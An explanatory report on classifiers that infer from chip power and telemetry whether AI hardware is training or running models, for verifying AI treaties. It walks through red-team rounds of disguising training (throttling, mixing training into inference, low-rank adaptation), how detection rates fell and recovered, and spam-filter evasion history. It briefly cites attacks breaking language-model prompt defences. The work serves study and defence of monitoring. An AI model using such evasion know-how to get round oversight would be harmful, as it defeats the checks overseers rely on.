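# Keeping compute workload classifiers reliable over the life of an AI treaty

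## What is a compute workload classifier, and why would it have to change?

A compute workload classifier is a program that uses measured signals, such as the electric current a chip draws, to classify what AI chips are doing as training a model, running one, or something else. Researchers have proposed using such programs to check compliance with international agreements that would limit AI development. Under such an agreement, an operator runs the monitored chips and may try to cheat, while a verifier checks the operator's compliance. The signals are physical side effects of computation, so the verifier can measure them without seeing the operator's code, data or model. But the classifier is reliable only for work that resembles the examples its makers used, and both AI work and attempts to disguise it keep changing. Governments usually intend treaties to last for years or decades, so the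 classifier would have to be updated during that time.

### What the agreements would limit

Training is the process that produces a model. A program passes data forward through a network of numerical parameters, compares the output with the desired one, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. It repeats this many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which data passes forward only and the parameters do not change.

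Both activities consist of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass takes four more. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For comparison, a United States executive order, in force from October 2023 until it was withdrawn in January 2025, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

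According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, and much of the gain in AI ability came from that growth. Compute is also easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, because advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer rules that ban dangerous development directly, but they think nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write them, so the size of a training run serves as a rough proxy for danger. They would let inference continue because switching off the chips that run it could lose a great deal of economic value and interrupt critical services.

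*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Some of them set a compute threshold, a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Any collection of chips that could exceed the threshold needs monitoring. An operator with a large collection will say it is running finished models for customers, and the verifier needs a way to check this.

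Opinions differ on how much of the testing a classifier could do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others:

- security features inside AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors, for example for power
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
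- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues put workload classification outside their six layers of verification, among the supplementary mechanisms, because the answer "training" or "inference" is too coarse for most of the rules they have in mind, such as a duty to test a model for particular dangers. Rahman and Tajdari instead present their classifier as evidence for one of the layers, monitoring built into the chip. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of rule. If a treaty simply forbids large training runs, the verifier mostly needs to know whether a workload is training or inference. Baker and colleagues accept that for rules about development alone, it can be enough to establish how much computing went into development and then examine that part closely. Even then, the classifier provides only part of the evidence. The verifier adds up the chip-hours it can attribute to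 permitted work, by whatever method, and checks whether enough remain for a violation.

### From sensor reading to alarm

Rahman and Tajdari's prototype, for example, starts with telemetry, the readings taken while chips run. Once a second, their software collects nine signals that recent NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI chips) already report, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and data transfer rate. An operator who controls the software could forge these numbers, so the scheme also needs protected hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid that need by using the verifier's own current probe on the chip's power supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses a similar probe.

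The program then cuts the stream of readings into time windows (30 seconds long in Rahman and Tajdari's main results) and reduces each window to 166 summary numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are statistics such as the average and the spread, with 13 for each of the nine signals. Most of the others describe change over time, for instance whether power rises and falls at a regular interval, or how quickly memory use reaches a plateau. These are needed because levels alone don't reliably separate training from other work. On one type of chip, 101 of the 286 non-training configurations the researchers tried had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

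The classifier then gives each window a score, which is the estimated probability that the window contains training. Rahman and Tajdari compute it with a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each sort the window by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. In the version meant for deployment, one forest separates AI from other computing, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator gains little by holding the chip at levels typical of inference.

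A window is flagged if its score exceeds a decision threshold, which is unrelated to the treaty's compute threshold. The verifier can change the decision threshold without refitting the program. Lowering it catches more training but also flags more innocent work. Because one flagged window is weak evidence, Kimpson adds an alarm rule. An alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows are flagged and ends after five consecutive unflagged windows. People follow up on an alarm by questioning the operator or carrying out an inspection.

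Two rates measure how well the classifier works. The detection rate is the share of training windows it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows it flags. Suppose a verifier watches one chip for a day, which makes 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and the chip secretly trains for one hour, or 120 windows. The classifier flags 108 of those 120 windows and 83 of the other 2,760, so its detection rate is 90% (108/120) and its false-alarm rate is 3% (83/2,760). But only 108 of the 191 flags are correct, and on a day without cheating every flag would be false.

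The false-alarm rate in this example is close to the 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari measured on ordinary, undisguised work. At the example's rate, 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 864,000 flagged windows a day. An alarm rule reduces false alarms a great deal, though perhaps not enough. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 alarms a day. One alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate, but a real system would have to combine evidence across many chips before anyone investigated.

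False alarms also affect some operators more than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested five loads that involved no training but had a similar power pattern, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. All five scored as training. An honest operator whose customers happened to produce such patterns could come under suspicion every day.

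### Two ways to build one

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two approaches. In the first, the verifier runs examples of training and inference on its own chips, labels them, and fits a classifier to the results. It can include examples of disguised training, but only with disguises it has thought of. The classifier must then work on another country's chips, with software and models that the verifier may never have seen. Scher and Thiergart expect that a capable state could fool such a classifier at modest cost.

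Their alternative is to record a signature of approved work. Inspectors receive temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are running, say, inference on a particular model, and record the signals. After that, the verifier needs only the signals, and checks that they stay close to the recording. A cheat has far fewer options, because hidden training must resemble one specific permitted activity rather than just look unlike training, as under the first approach. The drawback is that inspectors need access to some of the most sensitive code a country has. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with home. Baker and colleagues propose a hybrid that would record the signatures on the verifier's own hardware. The operator would not have to expose its code, but the problem of transfer between chips would return.

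With either approach, the verifier has to keep updating the classifier after installing it. A classifier fitted to labelled examples becomes less reliable as the examples age, and a library of signatures needs a new recording, which requires new access to code, whenever the operator introduces a type of work with its own signature.

### Why accuracy would not last

The most obvious threat is evasion, which means running prohibited training in a way that makes the classifier label it as permitted work. In Scher and Thiergart's simple example, if training typically keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator can throttle training to 20%. The run then takes twice as long or twice as many chips, which a determined government might well accept. Subtler methods mix small amounts of training into a stream of real inference. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the hardest family of evasions cut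 detection to 43% when the classifier had not been trained on any examples of it. The natural response is to retrain the classifier on data that include the newly found evasion, but the operator can then look for another.

Classifiers also lose accuracy when nobody cheats, because the signals change as the technology does. Engineers call this drift, and new chips are one source of it. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted a classifier to one type of GPU and applied it to another, accuracy sometimes fell below 50%. When they fitted it to eight types and tested it on a ninth, accuracy was above 99%. That is encouraging, but all nine were NVIDIA products from four chip generations released since 2020, and the study did not include chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

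Serving software, which schedules customers' requests on the chips, is another source of change. A language model first reads the prompt in an arithmetic-heavy phase called prefill, then generates its answer token by token at a rate limited by memory speed. Reorganising these two phases for efficiency changes the chip's electrical pattern. Kimpson tested the effect of overlooking a phase by leaving prefill out of the recordings of approved work, and the check then flagged every window of prefill. Training methods change too. In tests by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, asynchronous training, in which chips do not wait for one another at each step, scored lower than bursty inference under two of three decision rules. A developer who switched to that method for ordinary engineering reasons could therefore lower the detection rate.

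The treaty's prohibitions may also change. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider how well enforcement would work as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. With a lower threshold, the classifier would have to cover smaller facilities and perhaps unfamiliar chips. A change in the kind of work that counts as dangerous would require a more fundamental update. Baker and colleagues point out that models increasingly learn from data that other models generate, and generating data is inference. Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would label most of the compute in such a project as permitted. If the parties responded by restricting large-scale data generation, some of the old examples labelled "permitted" would now have the wrong label, even though their signals had not changed.

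The right response depends on which of these is happening. A surge of unfamiliar windows may come from a new evasion or a recent software update. Engineers can refit the classifier in either case once they know the cause, but they have no authority to decide that a new kind of work is forbidden.

### A fixed text and a moving part

Governments negotiate a treaty's text once, sign it, and in many countries submit it to the legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was signed in April 2010 and entered into force ten months later. Amendments often need ratification too.

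If the treaty text specified the classifier itself, including its features, decision trees and decision threshold, the parties would have to renegotiate for each new evasion method or generation of chips. Meanwhile, an operator who had found a gap could keep exploiting it. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds of evasion and retraining in a single study. A published specification would also let a cheat test evasion methods in private.

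If the treaty text left out the classifier altogether, states would be accepting in advance whatever program the verifier chose to install, and that program's mistakes could bring foreign inspectors into their most secret facilities. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a similar problem from 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. By Daley's account, each government chose its number based on how much uncertainty it would tolerate, not on the science. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

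A classifier's decision threshold sets how much hidden training the parties will risk missing in return for fewer false accusations, and that tradeoff is for governments to choose. But retraining the classifier can change the rates of both errors, so a routine technical update may also change the tradeoff they agreed to.

As of December 2026, no treaty uses a workload classifier. There are draft agreements, voluntary national commitments and the prototypes described above. One of the drafts, from 2025, would restrict large training runs to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Kimpson's experiments used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's used at most eight at a time. In August, Daley still treated a monitoring agreement between the United States and China as hypothetical. The research community is small but active. In May, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss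 how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI.

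## What happened when a classifier and an evader took turns?

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a contest between a workload classifier and an evader, playing both sides themselves. In each of five rounds, they looked for ways to disguise training, then refitted the classifier on recordings of those disguises. The refitted classifier detected every disguise included in its data each time. It did worse on disguises missing from the data. In the last round, when the evader knew how the classifier worked, its detection rate on these was between 43% and 87%. Later that year, Gargiulo and Kulp ran a smaller contest with a probe that belongs to the verifier. They found a similar gap and closed most of it with a new detection rule instead of more retraining.

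### Five rounds of evasion and repair

Rahman and Tajdari's data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the datacentre B200. They split the 1,396 runs that produced enough readings to use into 30-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, which gave 26,496 examples.

They first trained a baseline classifier only on ordinary work. When they left out one workload at a time and tested on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. On the full data, the random forest reached 98.2% and another method based on decision trees reached 98.1%. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features without considering how they interact, reached 89.8%.

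The evader then introduced 20 strategy families (groups of evasions based on the same idea), with 51 variants in total. The table shows how much of the disguised training each version of the classifier detected. Ranges run from the hardest case in the round to the easiest.

| Round | What the evader introduced | Previous classifier | Repaired classifier, family included | Repaired classifier, family left out | Repair |
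|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 families that change how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% | Retraining |
| 2 | 6 families, mostly lower memory use and imitation of other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% | Retraining |
| 3 | 2 families that present training as inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% | Retraining and new features |
| 4, one chip | 3 families, mostly combinations of earlier ideas | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% | Retraining |
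| 4, several chips | 4 families that spread the work over chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% | Retraining on multi-chip data |
| 5 | 2 families designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% | Retraining, new features and more honest examples |

The figures for the previous classifier show what detection rate a verifier could expect when a new evasion first appears, before there are examples to train on. These rates did not improve steadily. In round three, the classifier that had been retrained twice detected 48–57% of the new disguises, while the baseline classifier, trained on no evasions, detected 52–60%. Retraining on earlier disguises did not help against a new idea. In round four, the evader mostly recombined old ideas on a single chip, and earlier retraining helped a great deal. In the hardest case, the baseline classifier detected 19% and the previous round's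 classifier detected 83%.

The defender also gave the classifier new features when retraining it. In round three, these described how power and memory use move together and how much energy a job has used so far. In round five, they described how memory use settles at the start of a job, and the defender also collected more recordings of ordinary language-model inference on datacentre chips. Because the features and the data changed together, the recovery to 100% doesn't show how much each contributed. A treaty that let the verifier add new examples but froze the list of features would have blocked part of the repair in both rounds.

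The table also doesn't show whether a repair made the classifier more likely to mislabel honest work as training, because its detection rates cover only runs that used an evasion. A classifier that labelled everything as training would score 100% in every column.

### What the held-out strategy test measures

The figures for families left out of the data come from a held-out strategy test, which estimates how well a classifier will detect evasions that nobody has found yet. The tester removes one strategy family, fits the classifier to everything else, measures detection on the missing family, and repeats this for each family in turn. In Rahman and Tajdari's version, a classifier tested on a family from round three, for example, is trained on all the other families from rounds one to three.

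Training at low chip utilisation, one of the three evasion families in round one, shows why a retrained classifier should also be tested on a family left out of its retraining. The baseline classifier detected 11% of these workloads. Retraining on examples of the family raised detection to 100%, but retraining on only the other two families raised it to 59%. Having examples of the family therefore accounted for 41 of the 89 percentage points gained.

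Held-out detection averaged 92.2% across all 20 families. It was above 93% in 15 of them and 87%, 87%, 80%, 59% and 43% in the other five. The average is a fair forecast only if an operator picks a strategy at random. A government that had tested several in private would choose the one that worked best, so the low figures matter more for a treaty than the average.

The result also depends on how the tester draws the boundaries between families. The four multi-chip families in round four are versions of the two ideas from round three, adapted to run on several chips, so when the tester leaves one family out of the training data, similar ones remain. Detection of 99.6–100% therefore shows that the classifier can detect a new version of an idea it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would detect an idea unlike any in its training data.

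The test may be too harsh in some cases. The classifier that scored 59% had examples of only two other evasion families, while a real verifier would keep everything it had collected over the years. This objection is weaker for round five, because by then the defender had examples of the 18 families from earlier rounds and of the other family in that round.

### The same contest with the verifier's own probe

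All of these results assume that the operator hasn't forged the chips' readings. Rahman therefore proposes a follow-up with outside sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. The proposal appears in *Adversarially Robust Workload Classification Using Hardware Sensors* on Manifund, where researchers apply for funding.

Gargiulo and Kulp had already tried one outside sensor in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 honest recordings covered 17 families of open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 programs unrelated to AI. They recorded each language model during inference and three ordinary kinds of training. The classifier was again a two-stage random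 forest, with 30 features that don't depend on the absolute strength of the current. It was 97% accurate on model families left out of its training data.

They then recorded four evasion strategies on all 17 model families, which added 680 recordings and brought the total to 1,610. The next table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, with 95% intervals across the model families.

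| Strategy | Fitted to honest recordings only | Retrained, strategy left out | Retrained, model family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the parameter update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

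Low-rank adaptation is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute and changes only a small fraction of the parameters. It leaves a smaller trace than full training, and the 43% case in Rahman and Tajdari's last round was also based on it.

For this strategy, detection depended more on whether the classifier was trained on the evasion than on whether it was trained on the model family. A classifier with examples of the strategy detected it 86–100% of the time on unfamiliar model families, compared with 48–88% for a classifier trained on the model families but without examples of the strategy. This is good news for maintaining a classifier, since developers constantly release new models. But the evidence comes from one chip and one of the four strategies, because the retrained classifier detected nearly all of the other three in both cases.

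The added rule helped more than retraining did. The forest computes its features over the whole five seconds, so a brief parameter update hardly changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp knew that the update is limited by memory speed and draws less current than the work around it. They therefore wrote a rule that tests for a short dip:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

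Here "current" means the average current over each half-millisecond slice. Steady work gives a depth near 0, while recordings of diluted low-rank adaptation had a median depth of about 0.68. The rule changes the label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal's power at the dip lies below 10 kHz. The second condition excludes idle chips, which also draw less current but whose signal is mostly high-frequency noise.

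With this rule, even the classifier fitted only to honest recordings detected the hardest strategy 90–100% of the time. Without it, the classifier retrained on the other three strategies detected it 48–88% of the time. In this case, knowing which physical event to look for helped more than having examples of other evasions. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold using only honest recordings, but they devised the rule to catch this evasion. The 98–100% in the table therefore measures detection after a successful repair and does not predict how well the classifier would detect the next new strategy.

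The rule also adds false alarms on recordings that were not used to set its threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that the rule would relabel none of the honest inference and non-AI recordings, which guaranteed no extra false alarms on those recordings. When they set it on one part of the honest recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the classifier fitted to honest work, 2.5 points for the one with a strategy left out and 1.4 points for the one with model families left out. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so an extra 2.5 points would mean about 430 more false flags per chip per day.

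Retraining can do far more harm than that. Kimpson, whose own detector learns only from permitted work, used new recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One had been trained only on honest recordings, and the other had also been trained on the evasions. The new recordings included training hidden beside inference on the same chip. The honest-only classifier missed the hardest of these runs completely and flagged 2.4% of the windows of prefill, the phase of inference that processes the prompt. The retrained classifier caught every hidden run but also flagged 100% of the prefill windows.

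The retrained classifier would have flagged any operator who was processing prompts, even though the honest inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's data consisted of prefill-like work. Kimpson used a much smaller model and sampled the current about 50 times less often, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But a verifier would also face such differences, and Kimpson notes that nothing about either classifier showed in advance which way it would fail.

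### Does the defender have the advantage?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially when the training uses several datacentre chips. Their main reason is that the backward pass makes training on a given amount of text use about three times as much energy as inference on it. An evader can change when it uses this energy, or train less, but it can't avoid using the energy if the model is to learn.

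The argument implies a limit on how much an evader can hide, but it doesn't guarantee detection. A verifier can detect training from energy use only if it knows how much energy the permitted work should have used. Training on a given amount of text uses the same energy as inference on three times as much, so a verifier that doesn't know how many customer requests came in can't tell the two apart by energy alone.

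The first four rounds do support the claim. The lowest held-out detection rate rose from 59% to 80%, then 87%, then 98%, as one would expect if the classifier were learning something general about training. Evasion also left traces outside the chip. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the machine drew 68–80 watts. For four of the evasion families, it drew 180–230 watts because the disguise kept the main processor busy. A verifier with a wall meter could have had a second way to detect these evasions, though the evader was not trying to fool a wall meter.

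A detection rate of 43% may not be enough, because misses don't fall at random. If they did, and each window of hidden training had a 43% chance of a flag, Kimpson's alarm rule of three flags in five windows would have a 37% chance of raising an alarm in any given five windows. The chance of an hour of training passing without an alarm would be below 1 in 50,000. But the 43% is an average over three variants of one evasion, and an operator could keep using whichever variant the classifier missed most often. The calculation also doesn't allow for an evader who rehearses against a copy of the classifier until they find a method that goes unnoticed for hours.

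The main reason to doubt the claim is that the evader may not have tried hard enough. The same team played both sides, with the same ideas about what might work and no reward for winning as the evader. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models against malicious prompts, warns that a defence can look stronger than it is when tested only against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power. Its researchers designed attacks for 12 well-known defences and fully or substantially broke all of them.

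The comparison with workload classifiers is loose, because rewording a prompt takes an attacker almost no effort, while disguising training slows the training down. Rahman and Tajdari also did more than many of the teams criticised in that study, since their evader adapted to the classifier in every round. But the evader worked only within PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI, whereas a state could also write its own low-level code for the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp describe their four strategies as a first look and not a comprehensive test.

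Detection could be easier or harder in a real datacentre than in these small experiments. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, while a frontier training run uses many machines linked by a different kind of network. They expect large runs to be easier to detect because the chips must exchange data in characteristic patterns, some of which their classifier learned to recognise. That seems likely, but they ran the multi-chip tests before the evader had access to the classifier's internals. Their recordings of honest workloads also left out some of what a real datacentre runs, such as inference for many users at once and large data-processing jobs, either of which could raise the false-alarm rate.

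Gargiulo and Kulp also measured how much evasion slows training. On four models, their strategies reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with honest full fine-tuning, so a hidden run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long or need that many times as many chips. Rahman and Tajdari consider such evasion uneconomic at the frontier, and a company in a close race might agree. But a government that believed its security depended on the result could well pay three times the price. The slowdown may also overstate what the operator loses, because the inference that hides the training could be serving real customers.

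The evasion that is hardest to detect uses low-rank adaptation, which changes an existing model only within narrow limits. It is therefore poorly suited to building a new frontier model from scratch, a drawback that the speed penalty doesn't capture. In round five, the classifier detected full-model training under the same conditions 87% of the time without having had any examples of it. Classifiers would thus work better for a treaty that mainly forbids large new models than for one that also forbids improving existing models. On present evidence, the defender has an advantage against large, ordinary training runs whose operator doesn't know the classifier, but there is little evidence of a more general advantage.

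### Would the evader know the classifier?

Rahman and Tajdari call round five "a disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator, stealing the classifier and designing its training runs to evade it. If that comparison is right, the low detection rates in round five apply to a verifier whose classifier has been stolen, which good security would normally prevent.

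Between states, however, the evader may not need to steal anything. A government that lets a foreign program judge its datacentres will want to know what the program does, both to check that it isn't collecting secrets and to contest a false accusation. The other side will want to be sure nobody has tampered with the program. The simplest way to satisfy both governments is to let them both examine it, but that gives every operator with government backing the access the evader had in round five.

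Arms control offers a precedent. In a 2010 paper on nuclear disarmament, the UK government described a 2009 exercise at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. British participants played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons, and Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host. They tested two prototypes of an information barrier, a device that measures a sensitive object and reveals only a simple result. The two countries had designed the prototypes together, so the host knew the equipment the inspectors would use.

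Proposals for AI chips also favor openness. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a small secure processor that would enforce rules on an AI chip. Parties who distrust the processor's makers should be able to audit its design, and publishing the design in full is one of the options. An audit of the processor wouldn't have to reveal every number inside a classifier that runs on it, so the proposal doesn't settle whether the classifier should be open too. But a party that distrusted the processor's makers would have little reason to trust a classifier it couldn't examine.

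Secrecy might also fail even if the parties agreed to it. The hardest case in the essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is two hostile states with the world's best offensive hacking abilities. A verifier facing such an opponent could not count on keeping a program secret for years, particularly one installed at many sites in the opponent's country.

For these reasons, a treaty between rival states is safer if it assumes that the operator has full knowledge of the classifier. An operator who lacks that knowledge is a rarer and luckier case. But a national regulator has legal power over the companies it monitors and doesn't need to show them its methods, so Rahman and Tajdari's description of round five as a disaster is reasonable for domestic regulation.

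The relevant round-five result depends on whether operators have the classifier version in use. If the verifier can keep that version secret while older ones leak, the relevant result is 43–87%, the detection rate on families left out of the classifier's data when it was repaired after the evader studied the round-four version. If operators always have the current version, what matters is how well the round-four classifier detected an evader who had studied it, and that rate was as low as 6%. Retraining then brought detection of those evasions back to 100%, but the evader never got to study the repaired classifier.

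Cryptographers have long made a similar assumption. A rule named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs holds that a system should remain secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. A workload classifier has no key, but a verifier could keep other things secret, such as which chips it will sample and when. An operator who didn't know this would have to disguise its workload on every chip all the time and accept the full slowdown. That makes cheating harder, but it doesn't help against a disguise that the classifier can't detect at all.

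Rahman and Tajdari say that future work should include more rounds of the same kind, to find out whether the classifier gets harder to evade with each repair or whether an evader with full access can always succeed, and how much training speed the evader must give up to do so. They have invited other researchers to attack their classifier and publish what works.

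## What do spam filtering and malware detection show about a long contest?

Rahman and Tajdari's contest lasted five rounds. Email providers and antivirus firms have fought a similar one for more than twenty years, against opponents who profit when they win. Their experience shows that retraining works well against tricks the defender has seen, that accuracy starts to fall again soon after an update, and that tests make a classifier look much better than it is if they ignore when the examples date from. But these firms have a steady supply of correctly labelled examples and can change their programs whenever they like, and a treaty verifier would lack both advantages.

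### The cheapest disguise

In a contest, drift depends on the classifier itself, although engineers often treat it as coming from outside. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made this point and modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer loses something with every change to a message and gains if the message gets through. A rational spammer therefore looks for the disguise that works with the smallest loss, and uses it only if that loss is smaller than the gain. The filter's owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and loses much more by blocking legitimate mail than by missing spam.

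The filter used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the ratios as if words occurred independently. In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, a correct decision earns 1 point, a missed spam message loses 1 and a blocked legitimate message loses 10. Blocking a message then gives a higher expected score only if the message is more than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail.

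1. A sales pitch makes up 36 of every million spam messages and 2 of every million honest ones. The ratio is 18, so the filter blocks it.
2. The spammer adds a word typical of honest mail, which cuts the ratio to a third. At 6, the filter still blocks the pitch. A second such word brings the ratio down to 2, and the pitch gets through.
3. The filter's owner works out what the spammer will do. By chance alone, the padded pitch would make up 2 of every million spam messages and 1 of every million honest ones. But a rational spammer will also pad all 36 plain pitches, so the owner should expect 38 padded pitches per million spam messages. The ratio is now 38, and the filter blocks them.
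4. No rational spammer would still send the plain pitch. The filter therefore delivers it, including the honest copies it used to block.

In general, the owner replaces the old estimate of how common a message x′ is in spam with

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum covers every original message x that the spammer would turn into x′, plus x′ itself if the spammer would leave it alone.

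Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The ordinary filter let through 94 undisguised spam messages and blocked two honest ones.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adapted filter | Honest mail blocked by the adapted filter |
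|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 of 481 | 93 | 0 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 | 0 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 1 |

Padding spam with twenty extra words made the ordinary filter useless, and adapting the filter to expect the padding repaired it. But the result depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has adapted. In the example above, a spammer who found out could stop padding, because the adapted filter lets the unpadded pitch through.

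Dalvi and colleagues saw something similar when they ran the game for many rounds. After each round, the spammer built a new model of the filter from its decisions and chose new words to add. When the penalty for blocking honest mail was highest, the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values. Once spammers overused certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of honest mail. Spammers then dropped those words, and a round later the filter treated them as signs of honest mail again. This happened partly because each new model used only the latest round's mail. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this particular problem by keeping every earlier evasion in the training data.

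### When the spammer can test the filter

Real spammers don't know a filter's exact contents, but they can experiment. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much that helps. They trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a method that directly fits the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek then counted the words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

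| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts, with no access to the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Sends a few thousand test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Sends 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Once the spammer could run tests, the more accurate filter was easier to fool because it gave a few words very large weights. High accuracy on ordinary work is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will resist evasion. Testing would also be easier for an operator with a copy of a workload classifier than for a spammer, who has to send tens of thousands of messages and check which arrive.

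Lowd and Meek considered making the filter give some wrong answers on purpose, but a spammer can repeat each test and average out the noise, while honest users suffer the errors. Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. The attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and 99.9%, but after retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as they had before it.

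This matches the 100% detection that Rahman and Tajdari reached for every family in their training data, and it has the same limitation. Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters on the same word lists that the retraining data contained. A spammer could test the retrained filter and find other words that work. Lowd and Meek's defence works only if retraining outpaces this search, which they assume but don't show. For a treaty, the same assumption would depend on how fast diplomats and technical bodies can act.

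### Which tricks disappear

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, lets researchers follow the contest over a longer period. It has hundreds of hand-written rules, most of which look for a single trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". Each matching rule adds to a message's score, and the filter marks the message as spam if the score passes a set total. Running these rules on old mail shows when spammers started and stopped using each trick.

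In a 2006 study, Pu and Webb tracked spammers' tricks through about three years of spam. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, repeated the study on 169,274 other messages. It reports that 236 of Pu and Webb's 495 tests showed a trick dying out, 64 showed one persisting alongside the filters, and 195 showed a mixed or erratic pattern. About half the tricks died out in each study (51% in Irwin and Friedman's). Irwin and Friedman found 31% persisting, compared with Pu and Webb's 13%, but the difference may mean little because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own.

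A spam trick can disappear for reasons unrelated to filters. To check whether filters played a part, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in every release except the newest matched less and less spam after the release date. The share of spam with an invalid Outlook message identifier, for example, fell from 23% before one 2003 release to 1% after it. Other tricks survived detection. The share of spam with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after a rule for them appeared.

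The timing is discouraging for anyone who plans to update a classifier at long intervals. Each SpamAssassin release except the oldest, which had no predecessor for comparison, did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007. Its developers wrote rules for the spam they knew, and much of that spam had gone by the time users installed the release. Guerra and colleagues can't show that spammers were reacting to SpamAssassin in particular, since other filters were improving too. Still, SpamAssassin resembles a treaty classifier more closely than a big provider's private filter does, because anyone could read its rules and test messages against them at home, and the six releases came 9 to 29 months apart.

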